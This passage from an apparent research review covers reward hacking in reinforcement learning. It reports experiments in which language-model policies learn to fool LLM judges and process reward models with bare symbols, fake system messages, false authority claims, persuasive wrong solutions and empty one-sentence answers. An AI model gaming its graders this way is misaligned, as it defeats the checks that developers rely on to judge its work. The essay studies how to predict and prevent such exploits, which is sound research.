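They then sampled 4,000 responses from each fine-tuned policy on each set of problems to measure the actual propensities. They calculated the exposures and wrote down the predictions before starting GRPO. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses to each. Twenty-four *core* runs covered four judges, hard and easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and the last three were controls. A type counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted test answers had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

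### What exposure predicted

Twelve of the 36 runs ended in exploitation. In all twelve, the policy first exploited the flaw type with the highest exposure.

| Score | First exploit named correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | – | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited type above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing scores 0.5. Lyu and colleagues calculated it over the core runs, where nine of 336 combinations of run and type ended in exploitation. The false-positive rate scores well partly because it is easy to predict that a policy won't exploit something the judge never accepts. Predicting which of several working exploits will win is harder, and the false-positive rate was right only half the time.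 In five of the twelve runs, the winning exploit had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

The last row of the table tests whether less accurate judges are more at risk. A value below 0.5 means that more accurate judges tended to be more at risk, as with the two judges in the original puzzle. Ordinary accuracy can't predict which flaw training will exploit first, because it is a single number for the whole judge.

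The same two judges were among the four in the core runs. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), and the policy again exploited it more. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and a bare opening phrase on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Averaging false-positive rates over a whole type obscures differences like these, because the rate for a single example can differ from its type's average by as much as 67 points. The lowest exposure at which any exploitation occurred in the main runs was 1.92 rewards per step, and the original judge's top exposure passed that level only in the run where the policy exploited it.

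This explains the difference between the two judges well, but it doesn't fully account for the original experiment, where the policy found an exploit without having been taught any. Scale may be one reason. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. If an exploit appeared once in 10,000 responses and the judge accepted it 60% of the time, it would be rewarded about 0.5 times per step in the larger run and 0.015 times in the smaller one. However, a single reward counts for less in a larger batch, and the policy's propensities in the original experiment are unknown.

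On the three held-out judges, exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all five runs that had one, while the false-positive rate did so in three. The threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs.

The twelve successes are not fully independent, because the runs share three starting policies. Counting each starting policy once and adding the six described next gives nine policies. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw training would exploit first for all nine, propensity for four, and the false-positive rate for two.

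### When the two factors disagree

A sharper test sets the two factors against each other. In each of six more runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two types of worthless answer to the fine-tuning data, at 3% to 3.8% in total. One type had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. A second run of each of the three pairs below gave similar results.

| Pair | Type of answer | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited |
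|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | First, step 60 |
| 1 | Unsupported claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | First, step 40 |
| 2 | Opening phrase only | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| 3 | Unsupported claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | First, step 60 |
| 3 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

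The type with the higher exposure won all six runs. Predictions based only on the false-positive rate would have been wrong in the four runs with the first two pairs, and predictions based only on propensity would have been wrong in the two runs with the third pair.

The main runs had also supplied a formula for the timing:

predicted step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

An exposure of 3.33 gives a predicted step of 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153. All six exploits arrived within their windows, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. In the main runs, the policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for an exploit before that exploit took off, so a "fixed number" of rewards is only a rough description.

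These were also fairly easy cases. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if its two exposures were clearly different, and they dropped one planned pair because they couldn't tell from the measurements which factor would win. In the six runs, the winning factor's exposure was 2.3 to 3.8 times the other's. How well exposure predicts the winner when the two values are close is unknown.

### Blocking one flaw

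The obvious remedy for a known flaw is a rule that rejects answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one type of answer blocked, again writing down their predictions first. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate in none.

In two of these runs, the researchers blocked the exploit type that the judge accepted most often. This did not change which exploit became dominant, because the policy had been moving toward a different one. A developer who patches the flaw that looks worst in a static test could easily waste effort in the same way.

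In the other two runs they blocked the exploit that had dominated the previous run, and the policy adopted another only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In one of them it adopted the type ranked second by exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted type had a false-positive rate of 30%, while the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. Since GRPO rewards a response for scoring above its group's average, the policy had almost nothing to gain from this exploit, and it adopted the type ranked third instead.

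### Later takeovers

The first exploit is sometimes replaced by another. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other type took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had displaced it by step 300. Before training, its exposure was between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than that of any exploit that appeared first.

The comparison within groups also explains this. Early on, most responses are ordinary attempts, and the judge accepts perhaps a fifth of them. Exploits with false-positive rates of 61% and 90% both beat that average, so the one the policy produces more often spreads faster. Once the 61% exploit makes up nearly every response, the average is about 61% and that exploit stops gaining. A response using the 90% exploit still beats the average by 29 points, so that exploit spreads if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the policy had already stopped producing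 the 90% exploit, and the 61% exploit stayed in place.

Six runs in the experiment had a later exploit of this kind, and in each of them the later exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. Exposure is thus a guide to how exploitation starts, but the false-positive rate may be a better guide to how a long run ends, provided the exploit survives the early stages.

### Why exploitation needed hard questions

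All twelve cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No exploitation occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, even at exposures as high as 9.4. In seven of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the problems, exploitation occurred in the run on hard problems but not in the run on easy ones.

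GRPO's scoring accounts for much of this. Suppose the judge gives each of eight responses a 1 or a 0 and accepts a share q of them. An accepted response is then 1 − q above the group's average. The standard deviation, with the usual correction for small samples, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the accepted response's *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces it:

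advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response has an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. In the first ten steps, the three core judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so a successful exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

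*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, and proposed leaving the division out. That would help only a little here, because the advantage would then be 1 − q, which is about 0.79 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones, still a ratio of 2.2. Most of the gap exists because an exploit on a hard problem competes with few correct answers.

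Rejected exploits matter as well. If the judge accepts an exploit at rate f, its average advantage is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

With f = 50%, this is +0.75 when q is 20% and −0.31 when q is 65%. The same exploit against the same judge therefore grows on hard problems and shrinks on easy ones, where an honest attempt is more likely to succeed. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity to get a refined score, which also correctly predicted every first exploit in the main runs and the six runs with pairs. Its AUROC on the core runs was 0.993, slightly better than exposure's, mainly because it ranked the harmless exploits on easy problems lower. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

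Other experiments mostly support this. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested trained models on logic tasks of increasing complexity and found shortcuts heavily concentrated in the medium and hard tiers. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) complicates this. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model on short writing tasks and secretly added reward whenever a certain word appeared. When the model had to meet every stated requirement at once, which it almost never could, the word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps. This took 47 steps when the only requirement was one the model always met, and 77 when there were seven requirements it could gradually get better at meeting.

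Very easy tasks encouraged the exploit there because the secret reward was added to the reward for the task. A response could meet the requirement and also include the word, and once every response met the requirement, only the word distinguished them. In the mathematics runs, a worthless answer replaced an honest one, so the two had to compete. The "root cause" phrase from the complaint example can likewise be added to a response that does the task, so easy complaints would not protect against it.

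### How far the starting rate can be trusted

The evidence that propensity itself causes exploitation is somewhat weaker than the evidence that exposure predicts it. In the core runs, exploitation followed in 0 of 112 cases at the lowest fine-tuning share, 2 of 112 at the middle share and 7 of 112 at the highest. The trend is in the expected direction but just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Countdown-Code* provides firmer support. It fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied only the share that showed cheating. In all three small models tested, hacking began later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%.

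A policy's earlier training can also affect which exploit it uses. In the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on a few examples of tampering with the test, and it then used that method in almost every hack. A 3-billion-parameter model without that fine-tuning never tampered with the test and instead changed the target number in the puzzle. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

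A low propensity may only delay an exploit. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the secretly rewarded word appeared in 0.16% of the model's stories before training and in 47.7% after 100 steps. With 128 responses per step, the initial exposure was about 0.2, a tenth of the lowest level that led to exploitation in the mathematics runs (1.92). The story experiment used a learning rate a hundred times higher, and the stories had no other requirements to meet. The 1.92 threshold is evidently specific to the training set-up used in the mathematics runs.

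Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, make the same point on a larger scale. They ran 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when hacks reached half of a policy's responses. A policy that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that level. Even with the same starting policy, the timing changed with the learning rate, the number of responses per problem and the order of the problems. Putting easy problems first tended to make hacks reach half sooner, possibly because it left the hard ones for the end, where correct answers were too rare to compete with hacks.

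Onset varied a lot even between runs of the same recipe. Across eight recipes, estimates of the typical onset in five real runs, based on five other real runs, had an average error of 23.5%. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model had an error of 11.3%.

These results are compatible with exposure's success as a predictor. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits competing within a single run, where the learning rate, group size and problems were the same for all of them, while Deng and colleagues compared runs that differed in those three respects. Exposure can predict the order in which exploits emerge within a run without predicting when they will emerge in every run.

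The ranking has been tried on only one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, in short runs on problems with whole-number answers. All 14 types of exploit were known in advance, and none is a serious attempt at the problem, so the results don't cover a policy that learns to write fluent wrong answers. Flaws this crude may also be disappearing. Of two judges released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was badly fooled by only one of the 14 types, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of them on more than 1.5% of problems. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because no exposure reached even 0.17.

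### What a gamed prompt reveals

None of these experiments compared training with prompt search, but exposure suggests how the two differ. Telling the policy to use an exploit can raise the exploit's propensity to nearly 100% at once. If the judge then gives high marks, the developer learns that the false-positive rate is high, but learns almost nothing about the other factor, how often the policy would find the exploit without being told.

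The difference can be very large. Suppose a judge accepts a worthless answer 90% of the time and an optimized prompt makes the policy write it in 95% of responses. In a step of 256 responses, the judge would reward about 219 exploits. Without the prompt, the policy writes the answer at its natural rate of 19 in 174,760, and the judge would reward about 0.025 exploits per step, or 7.5 over a run of 300 steps. The exploits in the main runs needed at least 234 rewards to begin spreading rapidly. The prompt would have exposed a serious flaw that the policy would probably never learn to exploit in a training run of this size.

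Prompt search may also pick a different flaw from the one training exploits first. Since a prompt can ask for any behavior, the search should tend towards exploits that the judge accepts most reliably, which amounts to ranking them by false-positive rate. That ranking correctly predicted the first exploit in only six of twelve runs. It might do better at predicting which exploits take over later.

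EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* supports the distinction between what a model does when asked and what it does unasked. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit flawed programming tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on known exploits and tested them on new kinds. Two of the four, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, would have seemed equally risky in a test that asked for exploits, since each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still succeeded in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

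Forcing an exploit and then adjusting for how likely the policy was to begin that way by itself can greatly underestimate the exploit's natural rate. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried a version of this on a model during fine-tuning. The researchers made the model begin with reasoning that led towards an exploit, recorded how often one followed, and weighted the result by the probability that the model would have written that beginning unaided. At the earliest checkpoint they estimated a rate of three in a billion, but the true rate, from ordinary sampling, was about three in ten thousand. Early exploits mostly came from innocent-looking reasoning, and at one early checkpoint 62.5% of them contained no word suggesting an exploit. Deliberate exploits were therefore a poor guide to the accidental ones that reinforcement learning has to work with at first.

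A developer can still use prompt search to find candidate exploits and measure how often the judge accepts them. The developer would then remove the optimized instructions, sample the policy under the prompt planned for training, and count how often each exploit appears. If training will use the optimized prompt, the policy will already produce the exploit often, and training could reinforce it from the start.

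Runs with more responses per step need a larger sample to rule out an exploit. If an exploit is absent from 4,000 responses, its propensity is below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. At 256 responses per step, that limits its exposure to about 0.19 rewards per step, well under the level that led to exploitation in the mathematics runs. At 8,192 responses per step, its exposure could still be as high as about 6.

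## Fluent wrong answers and the strength of the judge

Lyu and colleagues tracked worthless answers, but a judge can also reward a complete, readable solution that is wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and found that nearly all the answers that fooled the judges were of this kind.

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28. It then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

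Wang and a language model read 220 answers that a judge had accepted but the answer-checking program had marked wrong, and the language model classified the first error in each. The first error was a wrong plan (for example, a missing step) in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Another five answers were correct, but the program had misread them. In 11 of the 12 pairings of policy and judge, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, so the policies weren't padding their solutions.

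Low exposure gives no protection when the exploit is an ordinary mistake, which the policies here did not have to discover. Early in training against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy got about 76% of its sampled answers wrong, and the judge accepted about 27% of such answers. With 64 responses per step, that is about 13 accepted wrong answers per step, whereas Lyu and colleagues had to add the crude exploits artificially.

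### Two accounts of what sets the pace

Wang tested two explanations for how quickly and how deeply a policy learns to fool its judge. In the *gap account*, both depend on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. In the *judge account*, both depend on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

One source of the gap account is Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, and the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference:

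P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_model − E_overseer)/400))

An overseer with an equal rating has a 50% chance, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

The ratings in this formula measure skill at a particular game, and general capability doesn't always improve both sides equally. In debates about factual questions, greater capability helped judges but not debaters, so the outcome depended mainly on the judge. When the task was to hide or detect malicious code, capability helped the attacker much more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues also prompted models to play these roles rather than training any model against an overseer, so their results only indirectly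 support the gap account in reinforcement learning.

### Twelve pairings and the fooled fraction

Comparing the two accounts requires cases where their predictions differ. Wang used two policies from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, both briefly fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang trained both policies against the same four judges, then added three other judges for the smaller policy and one other for the larger, for 12 pairings and 42 runs in total.

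Training ran for 150 to 250 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. The judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes".

For each pairing, Wang set an acceptance threshold that 80% of the policy's correct answers passed before training. Wang measured the false-positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold, and FPR₀ is its value before training. The *fooled fraction* is then

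(FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. If the false-positive rate rises from 27% to 86%, for example, the fraction is 0.59/0.73, or about 0.81. Wang measured the depth of hacking as the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

The smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 33%, had these results:

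| Judge | Judge AUC | FPR before | FPR, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
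| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

AUC is the same measure as the previous experiment's AUROC. Here it measures how well the judge's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, among answers the policy wrote before training.

### More acceptance, but not more accuracy

Acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%. But held-out accuracy, averaged over runs, did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any check in any pairing. Accuracy had fallen by the end under most judges, which is overoptimization. It stayed level under the strongest judge, so the result there was reward hacking without overoptimization.

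Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe doesn't work. Wang repeated the training with a gold reward, given only for correct final answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could learn from this recipe. The smaller one gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is too uncertain to count as learning. The smaller policy's collapse under the weaker judges can therefore be attributed to those judges, but its failure to improve under any of the judges can't.

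Even for the larger policy, the results under the strongest judge and the gold reward were close. The policy's best average gain under that judge was 3.4 points, well within the interval for the gold reward. The experiment clearly shows that weak judges did harm, but it does not show that training with the best judge improved the policy less than training with the correct answers.

The result also depends on how the policy produces its answers. In the first 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose by 23 points when Wang sampled answers at random. With greedy decoding it rose by only 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Training had mostly made the policy more likely to give the answer it already favoured, and training with the gold reward had the same effect early on.

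For a product that samples its answers, this would still be a real improvement. In 11 of the 12 pairings, accuracy on the training samples rose and then fell, much as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In 33 of the 42 runs, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 before that accuracy peaked. A developer who checked only sample accuracy during training could see it rising while the judge's performance worsened.

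### Capability gap or judge?

Wang expressed the capability gap as a difference between two logits, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71), or 2.40. Before running the relevant experiments, Wang chose two comparisons, each between two policy-judge pairings, in which the pairing with the larger gap had the weaker judge. The table gives the training steps at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3 and 0.5.

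| Comparison | Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Gap | Step at 0.3 | Step at 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge in the pairing with the larger gap was fooled sooner and to a greater extent. If the gap determined how quickly a judge is fooled, that judge should have lasted at least as long as the other. In the first comparison, the pairing with the larger gap reached 0.5 about 3.5 times as fast. It also reached 0.3 after the policy had moved 5 to 7 nats, compared with 13 to 16 for the other pairing.

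The gap account also predicts that the larger policy will fool the same judge sooner, because the judge has less of an advantage over it. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy took longer to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 (23 steps against 17). With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the two policies took about the same time. The larger policy did reach 0.5 sooner with that judge, but the fooled fraction settled slightly below 0.5, so small fluctuations could determine when a run crossed that level.

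Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between judge AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that separated right from wrong answers better tended to be fooled less. The correlation between the gap and depth was −0.30, which was not clearly different from zero. However, the interval for the difference between these two correlations just included zero, and neither measure clearly predicted the speed of hacking.

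Separating the two accounts requires comparisons between policies, and Wang had two. More judges alone wouldn't be enough, because for any one policy the gap is the judge's logit AUC minus a constant, so AUC and the gap rank the judges identically.

A judge's AUC also depends partly on the ability of the policy whose answers it grades. All four judges that were used to train both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. Similarly, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and graders and found that graders had more trouble detecting the errors of stronger solvers.

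These results seem to conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues, where judges with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more at risk. The kind of exploit probably explains the difference. A judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions is weak evidence of whether it will accept a lone symbol. But when the exploit is an ordinary wrong solution, AUC measures the weakness that training exploits. Wang also used only general-purpose judges, whereas the most exploited judge in the earlier puzzle had been fine-tuned for grading.

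### Judges of the same size

Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, as with the reward models of different sizes in Gao and colleagues' work. Size was a poor predictor across families, where the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo-2). AUC ranks these three correctly but does not predict the fooled fraction precisely. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC but fooled fractions of 0.82 and 0.67.

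Even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end, up from 16% for the smaller policy and 22% for the larger. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports that stronger graders in medicine and science greatly reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its policy, with Qwen3-0.6B judging a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. The policy almost completely fooled both this judge (0.98) and a judge of its own size (0.97), so the smaller judge had hardly any room to do worse. The policy reached 0.3 at about the same step with both judges. The smaller judge also solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the policy's 61%, and came from a newer model family. This pairing therefore can't show what happens when the judge is much less capable than the policy.

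Wang's study has other considerable limits. It used one set of easy problems, one judge prompt and two to four runs per pairing. The judges answered in a single word without reasoning first. In a check of 300 answers that the judges had accepted but the program had marked wrong, 5.7% were correct, including 12 of the 50 from the larger policy under the strongest judge.

### A blind test of early warning signs

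Wang also looked for a measurement that could predict the depth of hacking before training. On the first eight pairings, Wang tested eight candidates against three simple baselines, including AUC. The best predictor was the *calibration slope*, which measures how quickly the chance that an answer is correct rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with depth was 0.95 (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.76 for AUC.

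Wang then fixed the predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges, two from OLMo-2 and one from Llama. The calibration slope ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ranked all three. The average error in predicted depth was 0.19 for the slope and 0.095 for AUC.

The slope failed because it mostly reflects the scale of a judge's raw scores, which differs between model families. Choosing the best of eight candidates on eight data points also favours a candidate that fits those points well by chance. But the test doesn't establish that AUC is a good predictor, since a random ranking of three judges has a one in six chance of being right.

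### Whether the same errors fool another judge

If an exploit works on only one judge, a second judge can reveal it. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and scored them with Llama 3.2 3B. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly worked on Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. The negative value means Llama accepted them less often than the policy's original wrong answers. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges had somewhat higher fractions on Llama, from 0.07 to 0.36, although some of the answers counted as fooling the strongest judge were actually correct.

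Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that exploits carried over more easily to other judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K questions and graded its own answers without a reference. Zhou then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families accepted many of the same errors. In one run, a panel that required all three judges to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

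Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model and found hacking in only three of five runs. A Qwen judge also graded the answers from two of those three runs, and its false-positive rate rose from about 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. By Wang's formula, these increases correspond to fooled fractions of about 0.41 and 0.45, somewhat above the highest in Wang's own test.

The format of the answers may be part of the reason. Zhou's main experiment suppressed the policy's reasoning, which also explains its low accuracy. The same 4-billion-parameter model could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out first. Wang's policies wrote out full solutions, which gave a second judge more chances to detect a mistake.

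Since the judge could solve most of the problems, Zhou tried making it use that ability when grading. Telling it to recompute the answer made little difference, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, the rate fell to 1.2%. This rule works only if the judge can usually solve the problem. In a similar test on code, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

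### What a prompt can and cannot reveal

Crude exploits are fairly easy to test for with trivial answers like those of Zhao and colleagues, and a prompt search could find a prompt that tells a policy to write them. But a judge that passes such a test, as a newer one did for Lyu and colleagues, may still miss an arithmetic error in a neatly written solution.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add that nearly all published false-positive rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that such tests understate how often a policy in training will produce errors the judge accepts. The false-positive rate of Wang's strongest judge is consistent with this suspicion, since it almost tripled for the smaller policy during training.

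A prompt search might still raise the score by adding instructions to write short, confident solutions. The optimized prompt would then contain only sensible-looking advice about style, and a reader could easily miss the exploit. Neither Wang nor Zhou tried a prompt search.

Best-of-n seems a better training-free test for persuasive errors because it selects whatever the judge favors, without anyone having to describe what that is. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept one that the model itself accepted, if there was one. With a single program, the acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. The test still needed a gold measure, in this case the hidden tests.

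Training can also reward errors that are too specific for a general instruction to produce. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 percentage points, because the policy had mostly memorized a particular wrong answer to each training question.

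Preferences about the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded length, the policy also wrote longer answers to questions outside the training set. A tendency to reject a whole category of answers carried over too. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions not used in training. An instruction could produce either of these behaviours, so a prompt search has some chance of finding them. It is much less likely to find hundreds of unrelated wrong answers that the judge happens to accept.

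## Graders of reasoning steps under increasing pressure

Wang's strongest judge accepted a solution in which only the last addition was wrong. A grader that scores each step separately should be better at catching such a mistake, and developers train *process reward models* to grade this way. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models under increasing pressure, first with fixed edits to solutions, then with a direct search for high-scoring text, and finally with reinforcement learning. Their results show how well tests that take little compute predict what happens when a model is trained against the grader.

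### How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the solution up to that step. A developer has to combine these scores into one reward. Two of the graders, Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest score.

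If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the last-step rule gives a reward of 0.7 and the lowest-step rule gives 0.2. The lowest-step rule gives a low reward for a single bad step however good the others are, but it gives no credit for progress, so a solution consisting of one harmless sentence that scores 0.95 earns a higher reward than a complete, correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.9.

### What fixed edits revealed

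The first stage used solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked where each solution goes wrong. GPT-4o edited these solutions in eight ways. Four kept the meaning, so a good grader should ignore them, and the other four should lower the score. The table gives the average change in score on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
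| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Terser steps | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording hardly affected either grader. Qwen was much better at detecting changed numbers and unfounded assumptions, but it often gave a high score to a solution that belonged to a different question.

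The paper's results for Skywork on that last edit are inconsistent. The text describes a reliable penalty, with most changes near −0.8, but the table gives a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. Both the text and the table show Qwen's weakness.

### Training against two of the graders

The direct search raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on wrong solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. However, it raised the larger Skywork model's score by less than 0.1 and failed against Qwen.

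For the last stage, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using a process reward model's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork model providing the reward, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

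This is clear reward hacking, but accuracy is an insensitive gold measure here because a policy this small can solve almost no AIME problems, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The paper also has no run rewarded for correct answers, which would have shown whether the policy could learn from these problems at all. A policy that almost never gets reward without exploits is especially likely to learn them, as Lyu and colleagues found on hard problems.

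The two policies hacked in opposite ways. Under Qwen, the policy answered every problem with the same one-sentence introduction to a solution, which contained no mathematics. The sentence made no claim that could be wrong, so its lowest score was high. This collapse tends to be permanent, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce once all the responses in a group are identical.

Under Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472, so style accounted for

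(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

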